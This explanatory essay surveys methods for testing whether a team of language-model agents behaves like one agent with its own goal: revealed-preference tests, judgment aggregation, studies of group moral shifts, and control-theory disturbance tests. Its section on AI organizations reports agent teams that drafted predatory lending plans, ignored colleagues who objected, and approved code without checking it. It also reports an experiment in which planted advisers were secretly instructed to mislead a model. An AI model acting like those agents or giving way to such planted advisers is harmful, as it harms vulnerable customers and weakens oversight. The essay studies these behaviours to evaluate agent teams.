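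Testing a two-member team requires at least three goods and three observations. With two goods, each member might care about a different one, and with two observations, a different member might have decided each time, as in the turn-taking team. The supplement to the 2007 article calls this second arrangement a "situation-dependent dictatorship". Even the warehouse's worst contradiction between two weeks is therefore compatible with efficient bargaining. By the same reasoning, testing a three-member team requires at least four of each, so the warehouse manager could never reject efficient bargaining with records of gloves and tape alone.

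The 2005 working paper of the same title gives a case that two members cannot explain:

| Observation | Prices of the three goods | Quantities bought | Cost | Cost of the other two purchases together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 1 | 45 | 43 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 5 | 2, 1, 8 | 45 | 43 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 2 | 1, 8, 2 | 45 | 43 |

Any two of these purchases are inconsistent with a single set of preferences. If the two members took turns deciding, one of them would have made at least two of the three purchases and so would be inconsistent. Efficient bargaining can't explain the purchases either. The first two observations imply that each member prefers one of the first two purchases to the third. In the third observation, the household could have bought the first two bundles together for 43 and had 2 left over, so its actual choice was inefficient.

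The test becomes hard to run on long records. For each pair of observations, the preference might belong to the first member, the second or both, so the number of possibilities can grow as 3 to the power of the number of observations squared, or up to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for ten observations. The condition in this example is also necessary but not sufficient for a record to fit the collective model. Cherchye and colleagues construct seven observations that satisfy it and still don't fit the model, and they use a separate condition to confirm that a record does fit.

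Running both tests on an AI team would separate some ways of deciding but not others:

| How the team decides | One utility function (GARP) | Efficient bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent member always decides | Passes | Passes |
| Each member spends a fixed share on the one product it wants | Passes | Passes |
| Consistent members take turns | Fails at some prices | Passes |
| Orders are random | Fails, given enough weeks | Fails, given enough weeks and products |

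### Detecting coordination among radars

Engineers have applied the household test to machines. In *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022) consider a target, such as an aircraft, tracked by several radars that adapt their signals to its movements. They study how the target could detect whether the radars are coordinating, which they define as dividing a limited amount of power Pareto-efficiently.

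The test treats the target's manoeuvres as prices and the radars' signals as purchases. Unlike an economist with survey data, the target can run an experiment, because it chooses its own manoeuvres. It measures the network's total output with one receiver and part of each radar's output with another. It then checks whether the total can be divided among the radars so that each one's share is consistent with maximizing its own utility function. If so, the target can also reconstruct utility functions that fit and use them to predict the radars' responses.

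In a simulation with three radars and ten manoeuvres, the test correctly found that efficient radars were coordinating. The researchers then ran it on 100 data sets from radars that chose their signals at random, and five passed, a false-positive rate of 5%.

Measurement noise can make a consistent network look inconsistent. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, calculate how far they would have to relax Afriat's inequalities for the measured signals to pass. They then simulate the noise many times to see how much relaxation noise alone would require. If the measured signals need more relaxation than noise can plausibly explain, the detector rejects coordination.

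The detector's guarantee about false alarms is easy to misread because coordination is the default hypothesis, so a false alarm means rejecting coordination when the radars are coordinating. The tester can set a limit on how often that happens, but there is no limit on the opposite error, reporting coordination where there is none. A developer who worries about overlooking a collective agent would want the guarantee the detector provides, but one who plans to shut down a team because it passed the test would want a limit on the opposite error.

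In the simulation, the score for coordinating radars fell toward zero when there was almost no noise, which is when it should be highest. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest a possible mechanism and leave the question for further study.

A larger problem for AI teams is that the test can count independent agents as coordinated. The 2023 version requires each radar's signals to satisfy Afriat's inequalities separately, so three radars that had no contact would also pass if each made the best use of its own power budget. Economists would expect this, since consumers who face the same prices and spend their own money well also reach an efficient outcome without meeting. The simulations compared coordinating radars with random ones. Telling coordinating radars apart from competent radars working alone would be much harder.

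### What language models choose

Chen and colleagues gave the GARP test to GPT-3.5-Turbo. In each of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. The researchers used four pairs of goods: two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They repeated the 25 tasks 100 times for each pair, and gave similar tasks to 347 people in the United States.

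The model satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of the 100 repetitions, depending on the goods, and its average efficiency index was between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for the people. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, left the index about the same but led to more invalid answers. Telling the model to act as a person of a particular age, sex, education or ethnic group made no significant difference.

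Small changes in wording made a large difference. The original instructions gave prices as "1 point = X units". The researchers reversed this to "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget unchanged. The table shows the average index for both versions and for a third in which the model picked from 11 options instead of naming its own amounts.

| Goods | Original wording | Reversed prices | 11 options |
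|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or another | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People also became less consistent under these changes, but not by as much as the model. With reversed prices, the model almost stopped responding to prices for most of the goods, and when it divided money with a stranger, it tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive. Chen and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar formats the model relied on common phrases in its training text, such as an equal split. This matters for teams because members receive prices, budgets and options in whatever form other members write them. If the forecaster changes how it lays out a table, the buyer's choices might become inconsistent even though its goal has not changed.

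Later work suggests that results also vary between models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) ran similar tasks on GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models. Llama and Qwen may fall within the human range, while GPT and DeepSeek scored higher. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the index to moral questions by giving models the same survey repeatedly with different, overlapping sets of answer options.

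Andrews reviews more of this literature. When Wen (2025) assigned models specialist roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert, their compliance with GARP fell substantially. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that later generations of models departed less from rational choice. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested related axioms for choices between gambles. They found widespread violations, but models complied much better when they reasoned more before answering. Andrews warns that tests with two goods and few budgets may be too easy, and notes that experimenters can give a model far more tasks than a human volunteer would tolerate.

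Wen's result is the most worrying for agent teams, which usually consist of models in specialist roles. A team could fail GARP because its role prompts make each member erratic, so a failure would be weak evidence about how the members work together.

Andrews proposes using these tests in training as well as evaluation, by penalising a model according to how far its index falls below 1. This would push the model toward choices that some utility function could explain, without specifying which one. Andrews emphasises that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible goals. The penalty also would not guarantee a consistent team, since two members that each satisfy GARP could still violate it as a group if they took turns choosing.

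### Applying the test to a team's joint choices

The GARP studies above test one model at a time. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies agents in groups, but it measures the consistency of each agent's choices, not the group's. The agents, built on GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, choose which group to join. GPT-4 agents chose reliably between two groups only when the values they placed on the groups differed by more than about 0.15 on the paper's scale, while Llama-3 agents needed a gap of about 0.22.

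Across 2,400 trials, agents given a special prompt for reasoning about which group to join reached a stable arrangement, in which none wanted to switch groups, 73.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 41.8% for a standard prompt. In the researchers' theory, stability depends mainly on whether agents give the same answer when asked twice, even if the answer is a poor one. Stability in this sense is only about whether agents stay in their groups, so a stable group could still make joint choices that violate GARP.

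To test the warehouse team's joint choices, the manager would give the whole team a series of weeks with random prices and record only the final orders. The forecast must be the same every week, because a team that needs 60 boxes one week and 90 the next has good reason to order differently. Each run should start with the same stock and no memory of earlier weeks. The budget should be too small to cover the whole forecast, since the orders don't reveal the team's priorities if it can buy everything it needs. The manager should include at least four products so that the team could fail the efficient-bargaining test.

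The manager should also repeat some weeks exactly and measure how much the orders differ. They could then use Snow and Krishnamurthy's method to estimate whether the contradictions are larger than this variation would produce. For comparison, the manager would run the same weeks with random orders, with one model doing all three jobs, and with each member working alone in its usual role. The last of these would show how much inconsistency comes from the roles.

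If the team passes, one way to check whether it is just carrying out one member's goal is to combine its orders with those the member places when working alone. If each record passes separately but the combined record fails, no single utility function explains both. For example, the team might order five rolls of tape at $2 each when gloves cost $1 a box, while the buyer, working alone, orders five boxes of gloves at $2 each when tape costs $1 a roll. Each order is consistent by itself, but together they give an index of 0.5. The team would then be consistent in a way that the buyer's goal doesn't explain. If the combined record passes, the buyer may be in control, or the members may share a habit, and the manager would have to change the members' aims one at a time to find out which.

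If the team fails GARP but passes the efficient-bargaining test, the manager can look for what shifts influence between members, as Browning and colleagues did with partners' incomes. In a team of language models, the cause might be which member speaks last or writes the longest message. The manager could vary both and see whether the orders move toward that member's preferred product.

The warehouse also has to guess at demand, which GARP doesn't cover. Even if the forecaster assigns sensible probabilities and the buyer has steady preferences, the team's orders might not combine the two. Andrews describes a test for this case by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. It checks whether one set of probabilities and one concave utility function could explain all of the choices made between investments that pay out only in certain circumstances. Andrews writes that nobody appears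 to have run such tests on the choices of language models.

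## Whether a group's judgments are consistent and differ from its members'

Revealed-preference tests use only a team's final choices. Before the warehouse team places an order, its members also make judgments, such as whether demand will rise. A tester can check whether the team's judgments are consistent with each other and whether its members would have made the same judgments alone. Neither check directly detects a collective goal, because the way a team counts votes, talks or divides its work can also change its judgments.

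### Consistent members, contradictory votes

Suppose the team is considering a large glove order from a new supplier. All three members agree that it should order if demand will rise and the supplier is reliable, and not otherwise. They vote as follows:

| Member | Demand will rise | The supplier is reliable | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer | Yes | No | No |
| Approver | No | Yes | No |
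| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for ordering and rejects the order.

The team could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two premises and drawing the conclusion from them, but it would then place an order that two of its three members oppose. It could instead vote only on the order, but it would then reject the order even though a majority accepts each premise. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always give consistent answers, even when every member is consistent, if it counts all members equally and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question.

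Such contradictions also turn up by chance. If each member is equally likely to accept both premises, only the first, only the second or neither, a group of three has 64 equally likely combinations of views, and six of them (about 9%) produce the contradiction. In very large groups the figure approaches 25%, because each premise has majority support in about a quarter of cases, while only about a quarter of the members accept both premises themselves.

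So a contradiction may reflect only how the team counts votes. The same is true of some cases of consistency. Pettit has argued that a group has, in a sense, a mind of its own when it reasons from its own premises to a conclusion most members reject. That idea adds little to prediction here, because a model of three voters and a counting rule already predicts everything the team does.

Majority votes on rankings can also be inconsistent. Suppose the forecaster ranks three suppliers A, B, C, the buyer ranks them B, C, A, and the approver ranks them C, A, B. Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writing on church elections. A team that decided every switch by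 majority vote would pay a small fee to move from A to C, another to move to B and a third to move back to A, leaving it with its original supplier and less money.

### A committee that never takes a sure loss

A system that gives up resources only to end up back where it started can't be maximising a single utility function. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in the online essay *Why Subagents?* that a system that never does this may not be maximising one either. His counterexample is a committee that acts only by unanimous consent.

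In the warehouse, suppose the buyer cares only about tape and the approver only about gloves, and that the standing order changes only if both agree. Three orders are on offer:

| Order | Boxes of gloves | Rolls of tape |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 56 |
| B | 50 | 80 |
| C | 49 | 78 |

If A is the standing order, the approver vetoes a switch to B. If B is the standing order, the buyer vetoes a switch to A. The same happens between A and C. But both members would agree to switch from C to B.

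No utility function fits these choices. If the committee's refusals to switch meant that it valued A and B equally, and A and C equally, it would also have to value B and C equally, but it strictly prefers B to C. Still, no series of offers can lead the committee back to an option it has given up, because it accepts only changes that benefit both members. Economists would call its preferences incomplete because it doesn't rank A against B. Which of the two it ends up with depends on where it started.

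Wentworth argued that a financial market of utility-maximising traders need not have a utility function of its own, even if nobody can extract a sure profit from it. He also argued that any system that avoids sure losses despite incomplete preferences can be modelled as a committee of utility maximisers.

A manager who offers the team chains of trades and finds no cycles has therefore learned little. A more useful test would start the team from several different standing orders and offer it the same alternatives each time. Apart from ties, a single agent with a fixed utility function would end at the same order wherever it started, while the committee would often stay near its starting order.

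### Would the members trade their way to one goal?

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth later raised a problem with his own argument, claiming that the members of such a committee will tend to make contracts with one another and that these contracts will complete the group's preferences.

Suppose the supplier offers 10 boxes of gloves for 4 rolls of tape one week, and 10 rolls for 4 boxes the next. The buyer vetoes the first swap and the approver vetoes the second. If they had agreed in advance to accept both, the warehouse would have gained 6 boxes and 6 rolls, which both members would prefer. They could adopt a general rule of accepting any swap that brings in more units than it gives up. A team with that rule would act like one agent that values a box and a roll equally.

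The pressure toward such deals comes from the value the committee would otherwise forgo. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that competition gives systems a reason to avoid losing resources but no similarly strong reason to avoid preferences that depend on the path. The other answers that the reason is to avoid missing free gains, and expects very capable AI systems to take them.

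A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* disputes the conclusion, objecting that the argument considers only a "myopic veto rule", under which the committee refuses any trade that a member currently dislikes. A committee could follow a better rule and still have incomplete preferences. For example, it could compare plans for both weeks together and discard only those that are worse for every member than some other plan. It would discard the plan of refusing both swaps, because accepting both is better for each member. It could still accept either swap alone, or both, without having to rank those three plans against one another.

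The contracts matter in practice, though I find the commenter's point logically persuasive. Language-model members that can talk to each other can make deals like the one above, and the team may then start behaving like a single agent instead of a committee, even if the members' preferences stay the same. A tester would have to repeat the test after the members had worked together for some time.

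### Members who disagree about the facts

The swap agreement worked because both members knew what the supplier would offer. When members have different beliefs as well as different goals, the best deal between them has an odd feature, which Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proved in 2017. He considered a policy that is Pareto efficient for two parties when each judges it by its own beliefs. Such a policy maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, as an efficient household does, but the weights change as events unfold:

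weight now = starting weight × probability the party gave to what has happened since

Suppose the approver, who cares about gloves, thinks each coming week has an 80% chance of being busy. The buyer, who cares about tape, puts the chance at 40%. They start with equal weights. After one busy week the weights are 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1 in the approver's favour. After three busy weeks they are 8 to 1. If the first week had been quiet, the weights after it would have been 0.2 to 0.6, or 3 to 1 in the buyer's favour.

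Both accept this because each expects to be right, as in a bet on the forecast. The approver gives up influence over future orders after quiet weeks, which it considers unlikely, in return for influence after busy ones. If they had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and the team would act like one agent with a fixed goal.

A manager who saw tape lose out to gloves in the orders over three busy weeks might suspect that the approver was taking over or that the team had no stable aims. The manager could check by privately asking each member for a forecast every week. If members with better forecasting records have more influence on the order, the pattern fits an efficient deal. If members who send the longest messages have more influence, it probably doesn't. No published study appears to have looked for this pattern in a team of language models.

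### How consistent one model is

A team's inconsistency is hard to interpret unless the tester knows how inconsistent its members are. Chen and colleagues' budget experiments showed that a language model can be very consistent in one format and much less so in another. Two studies from 2026 test whether a single model's choices fit any ranking.

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four kinds of comparison: which of two cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each kind had 50 items. Every model compared every pair of items under four wordings and in both orders, repeating each comparison many times.

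Standard models of such data give each item a score and treat inconsistency as noise. They imply that if an AI picks X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time, it should pick X over Z at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. Chawla and colleagues found that in nearly every case, the choices violated this rule by more than noise around a single ranking could explain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

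They then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, drawn at random with fixed probabilities. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for the human data. To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, they predicted comparisons for pairs left out of the fit. Models with several rankings usually predicted these pairs as well as models with one ranking, or better. The gains were largest for the half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

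The extra rankings may not be extra goals. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its rankings and 41st in the most common one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues also say that nobody has independently checked whether the rankings correspond to anything inside the models.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) got a result less favourable to the idea of several rankings in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Grok, which of two moral violations was worse, such as disloyalty or damage to something sacred. Each model made 12 sets of choices, covering six levels of severity in both orders of presentation, for a total of 60 sets.

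In 36 of the 60 sets, one fixed ranking predicted at least half the choices for every pair, but in only 8 did it predict at least 90%. A mixture of rankings fitted 13 sets. The mixture test is demanding because it limits how the choice rates for different pairs can combine. If 90% of the rankings put X above Y and 90% put Y above Z, then at least 80% must put X above Z. If a model with those rates for the first two pairs chose X over Z only 55% of the time, one fixed ranking would still predict at least half its choices for every pair, but no mixture could produce those rates.

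The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chawla and colleagues tested which model predicts better when it also allows for random answers, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether the probabilities satisfy exact constraints. Wasson and colleagues also read each answer from the first word or symbol an AI model would produce, before it could reason, so their results may understate what those AI models can do.

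Wasson and colleagues' most useful finding for testing teams is that averaging can make answers look more consistent than they were. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or changed whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. But when they averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking that a mixture could also explain. Gemini had not passed the mixture test in any of its separate sets. Three models' averaged rankings matched none of the rankings in their separate sets. Similarly, a manager who averaged a year of the warehouse team's choices before testing them could find consistent priorities that the team had not had in any single week.

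### What a team's failure can show

Suppose the warehouse team's choices form a cycle in 15% of the sets of three suppliers that the manager tries. If the same language model working alone produces cycles in 14%, the team's cycles probably come from the model. If the model alone produces them in 3%, something about the team is responsible, which could be the counting rule, the role prompts or the members' different aims.

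Copies of the same model can produce cycles even when they have no conflict of interest. Suppose each of three copies picks one of the three supplier rankings from the earlier example, with equal probability, and sticks to it. All three pick different rankings in 6 cases out of 27, or 22%, and their majority vote then forms a cycle. Otherwise at least two copies pick the same ranking, and the vote follows it.

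A team can also be more consistent than its members without having a goal of its own. If a model makes its usual choice 80% of the time, a majority of three independent copies makes that choice about 90% of the time, because voting cancels some of the random variation. The manager should therefore compare the team with a vote among separate copies and with a single copy. If the team is much less consistent than both, that counts against treating it as one agent with one fixed goal. The team could still be one of the committees or efficient deals described above, so the manager would also need to look for effects of the starting point and of the members' forecasting records.

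### Moral judgments in pairs and triads

Besides checking whether a group's judgments are consistent with one another, researchers have compared them with the judgments its members make alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) does this with moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save several.

The study tested GPT-4.1 and five open-weight models. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated how acceptable the decision was from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to reach a consensus and end every message with a rating. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and a final rating.

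Groups rated the harmful decisions as more acceptable. The researchers report the shift as a change in log-odds, which was 0.31 over all the dilemmas. For "personal" dilemmas, in which someone harms a victim directly, it was 0.59. This means that the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in a group. Indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, produced no significant change, and pairs and triads did not differ significantly from each other. The size of the shift varied considerably between models:

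| Model | Shift in log-odds | Odds of a higher rating, group against solo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 1.65 | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 times |
| Llama3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 times |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (triads only) | 1.8 times |

The shift did not appear on every kind of question. On a set of dilemmas about acting and failing to act, groups of Qwen2.5 were less willing than single copies to approve harmful action. Groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma3 were less willing to approve harmful inaction, while Llama3.3 showed no significant change in either. On a questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes, five of the six models became more accepting of causing harm for a greater good. The questionnaire also measures equal concern for strangers and friends. Keshmirian and colleagues report that this concern rose overall, but most of their estimates for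 individual models are negative, so the direction of the change is unclear.

Human groups also tend to become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas, and a recent study attributes this to closer attention to consequences. The models showed no common mechanism. If a group goal of maximising welfare had emerged, one would expect to see its effect both when the harm came from acting and when it came from failing to act, but the effect did not appear in both cases.

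A published sample conversation suggests a simpler explanation. Two copies consider a parent who must hand over one child to an enemy doctor to save the other. The first copy rates the decision 2 and the second rates it 3. The first then moves to 4, and the second moves to 5, citing "moral resilience" among its reasons. Both copies praise and repeat the phrase as the ratings climb to 6, and in their private reflections they give 7 and 6. They keep complimenting each other, and neither lowers its rating during the discussion. The transcript shows how discussion can raise a rating without either copy starting with the goal of raising it, though one transcript can't show how often this happens.

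Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, demonstrate how strong the pull of other agents can be. One model answered questions with known correct answers after reading the opinions of five advisers, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading advisers, but accuracy collapsed once three of the five were misleading. With all five against it, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Longer arguments for the wrong answer also did more damage. A team's answer can therefore depart a long way from what its deciding member would have said alone because that member gives way to a majority. (In this experiment the wrong answer came from the researchers, so there was no question of a goal that the group had formed.)

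Keshmirian and colleagues included no condition that separates these influences. Compared with the solo condition, the groups had more text to read, more chances to reconsider, an instruction to reach consensus and another copy to agree with. A single model that argued with itself for six rounds would be a better baseline. Giving members different starting positions, as the researchers suggest, would also help. Suppose one copy starts at 2 and the other at 6, and the researchers vary which speaks first. If the final ratings are above 4 whichever copy speaks first, discussion favours harm for the greater good. If they are close to the first speaker's starting position each time, the models are probably conforming.

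### AI organizations

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied teams that produce finished work. They define an AI organization as a set of language-model agents that have different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal. Most of the researchers are at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its model Opus 4.1.

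Ten of their 12 tasks went to a simulated consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. Each request resembled conduct over which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a bank wants to increase its lending profits and has noticed that poorer households and some minority communities bring in the most money through fees and refinancing. The other two tasks went to a software team with a project manager and several coders. One was to recommend news articles that would get many views, and the misinformation got more views than the real news. The other was the sepsis program that Srinivasan and colleagues used.

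For the consultancy tasks, the researchers compared the group with one copy of the model that received a list of the roles and an instruction to simulate their discussion. This is a stronger baseline than a plain question because it rules out role-playing alone as the cause of the difference. Another language model graded the proposals on business value and on how well they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. The researchers call the second grade the ethics score. The software tasks had measurable results, such as the share of sepsis cases missed.

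On average, the organizations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. For the lending request, Shen and colleagues report in a summary on Anthropic's blog that the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. The organization scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. In one run, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial health programmes instead. An organization proposed seeking customers in postcodes with household incomes under $45,000, offering loans with built-in refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

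Refusals account for only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and organizations in the consultancy tasks. Single agents refused requests more often, and a refusal scores well on ethics, but removing refusals only reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original 7-point scale. Crowdworkers who did not know which proposals came from organizations also rated 74 of the proposals, giving organizations an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the grader's (a correlation of 0.57).

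The results depended heavily on the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Opus 4.5, most of the gap disappeared on two of the three kinds of task:

| Task | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis program | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

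Each figure is the organization's score minus the single agent's. On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved more ethically than Opus 4.1 by the same amount alone and in an organization, so the difference between the organization and the single agent did not change.

OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in an organization. GPT-5-mini's organizations often did worse than single agents on business because members failed to send emails or got the format wrong. The researchers also tried 90 consultancies with different sizes, structures and lines of communication. These differences had little effect compared with the share of members prompted to ignore ethics, which had a large effect.

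### A group goal, or divided work and discussion?

In the transcripts from Shen and colleagues, the agents in a team mostly seem to have divided the work. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that searched the web or projected revenue did their part without considering the whole proposal. On the news task, 30 of 50 single agents built systems that combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for unverified sources, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model with no explicit safeguards.

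Communication made things worse. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped writing to them. Each agent had a narrow task to finish and little use for colleagues who would not help with it, which is enough to explain the behaviour, even though it looks like a group protecting its aim from dissenters. Other agents responded to unethical ideas by adding caveats instead of rejecting them, and reviewers approved code without checking it against their own work.

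Leaving out members who object also changes a team's output, even if no member's judgment changes. Suppose each copy of a model independently refuses a certain request half the time, and a team of three copies goes ahead if any one of them is willing. The team will refuse only one time in eight. This selection effect could explain why organizations refused less often. It could also explain part of the gap between the proposals that were written, if the agents that stayed in the conversation had the fewest ethical objections.

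The warehouse manager could separate these effects by adding one feature of the team at a time:

| Arrangement | What it adds |
|---|---|
| One copy answers with all the information | Nothing (the baseline) |
| Several copies answer separately and the manager counts their votes | A counting rule |
| The copies see all the information and discuss it before answering | Discussion |
| The members work in their usual roles, each with part of the information | Divided work |

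Keshmirian and colleagues compared only the first and third of the four arrangements, and Shen and colleagues compared only the first and fourth. Their results show that teams can make different judgments from their member models, which is reason enough to test teams separately. The results don't isolate the cause of the difference, and neither study tested whether a team keeps pursuing one outcome as conditions change.

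The organizations' commercial goal came from the client, as the attacker's goal did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. To test whether an organization has a commercial goal of its own, a tester could reverse the request. The client would ask for a plan that protects poorer borrowers as fully as possible, without mentioning that the bank has to stay solvent. If dividing the work causes members to drop whatever their instructions leave out, the organization should protect borrowers more than a single agent would and neglect the bank's finances. If the organization has its own commercial goal, it should keep steering the plan back toward profit.

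## Disturbing the system to see whether it compensates

Steering a plan back after somebody has changed it is a form of compensation. A system with a goal should also compensate for other disturbances, reaching much the same result from many starting points and looking for another route when somebody blocks its usual one. A tester can therefore learn about a team's goal by interfering with the team and watching what it restores.

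Philosophers of biology have long treated persistence and plasticity as the marks of a goal-directed system. A persistent system returns to a path toward its goal after being knocked off it, and a plastic system finds such a path from different starting points. Neither is conclusive. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after every push, wherever it starts, but few people would say it has a goal.

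### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both ideas into numbers. Their measure of persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves the system makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. Suppose the warehouse team's goal is an order for 60 boxes of gloves, and the manager changes the draft to 40. The members then make 20 revisions, of which 16 bring the draft closer to 60. If a random revision would be equally likely to go either way, R is 0.5 and persistence is 0.6. If the order form allowed mostly increases, so that 75% of random revisions would also go toward 60, persistence would be only 0.2.

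To measure plasticity, the tester starts the system at several distances from the goal, plots the length of each path against its starting distance, and fits a straight line. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If drafts that start 10, 20 and 30 boxes away from the goal of 60 change by a total of 20, 40 and 60 boxes before reaching it, the slope is 2 and plasticity is 0.5.

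Lee and McShea measured persistence and plasticity in bacteria swimming toward a chemical that attracts them, and in a person using one finger to search a metal plate for a hidden heat source. The bacteria's persistence was mostly about 0.04, meaning that about 52% of their moves went the right way. Their plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another. The person was more persistent, scoring from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances, but had a plasticity of only 0.18. The two measures therefore seem to capture partly different things. Lee and McShea do not use the scores to compare the species, because the two tasks were so different.

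The measures also have no threshold above which something counts as goal-directed. The tester must already know the goal, and the system's tendencies must stay stable during the test. Each path must also be independent of the others, so the measures ignore interactions among the bacteria. This is a problem for agent teams, where the interactions are what the tester wants to study. The manager can avoid it by scoring only the team's joint draft, but must then start every run afresh so that members don't remember the last disturbance.

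### Pushing on a quantity to see whether the team pushes back

Testing for persistence and plasticity requires the tester to know the goal. The test for the controlled variable, a way of searching for the goal, comes from perceptual control theory, which William Powers and his colleagues developed to explain behaviour as the control of what an organism perceives. *You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) describes the procedure. The tester guesses which quantity the system is keeping steady, does something that ought to change it, and sees whether it changes. If it does, the guess was wrong. If it barely changes because the system acts against the disturbance, the tester tries other disturbances and accepts the guess only if none of them changes the quantity much.

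Marken's example is a beaver that may build its dam to silence the sound of running water. A tester could play the sound through a loudspeaker. If the beaver piled material around the speaker until it was quiet, the noise level might be what it controls. (Nobody had systematically run this test on beavers, though observations were consistent with the idea.)

Four equations in *Perceptual Control Theory* (2022) show why a controlled quantity barely moves. A system perceives a quantity, compares its perception with a reference value, and acts in proportion to the difference. Its action and the outside disturbance together determine the quantity. If the system perceives the quantity accurately, solving the equations gives

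quantity = (L × reference + disturbance) / (1 + L)

where L, the loop gain, measures how strongly the system responds to an error. Suppose the warehouse team tries to keep 60 boxes of gloves in stock and L is 9. The stock settles at 54 boxes, because a system of this simple kind needs some error to keep acting. If a thief then takes 20 boxes, the stock settles at 52. The theft would have lowered an uncontrolled stock by 20 boxes, but it lowers this one by 2, and extra orders make up the other 18.

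The manager can estimate this effect by running each disturbance twice, once with the real team and once with scripts that repeat the members' usual actions. If the scripted team ends up 20 boxes short and the real team 5 short, the real team has compensated for 75% of the disturbance. The comparison also guards against a false positive when a quantity stays steady only because the disturbance was too weak to move it. For the same reason, supporters of the theory describe the test in The Psychologist as observing both which actions the disturbances produce and what happens to the input.

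Some disturbances can also help show which of two quantities a system controls. Suppose the team usually buys 60 boxes of gloves at $10 each. It may be controlling the number of boxes or the $600 it spends on them. If the price rises to $12, a team that controls the number will spend $720, while one that controls spending will buy 50 boxes. Stealing gloves would not distinguish these possibilities, because replacing them changes both quantities. Similarly, Marken points out that a furnace's response to a nearby heater does not prove that the thermostat controls temperature, because a device that controls humidity might respond too.

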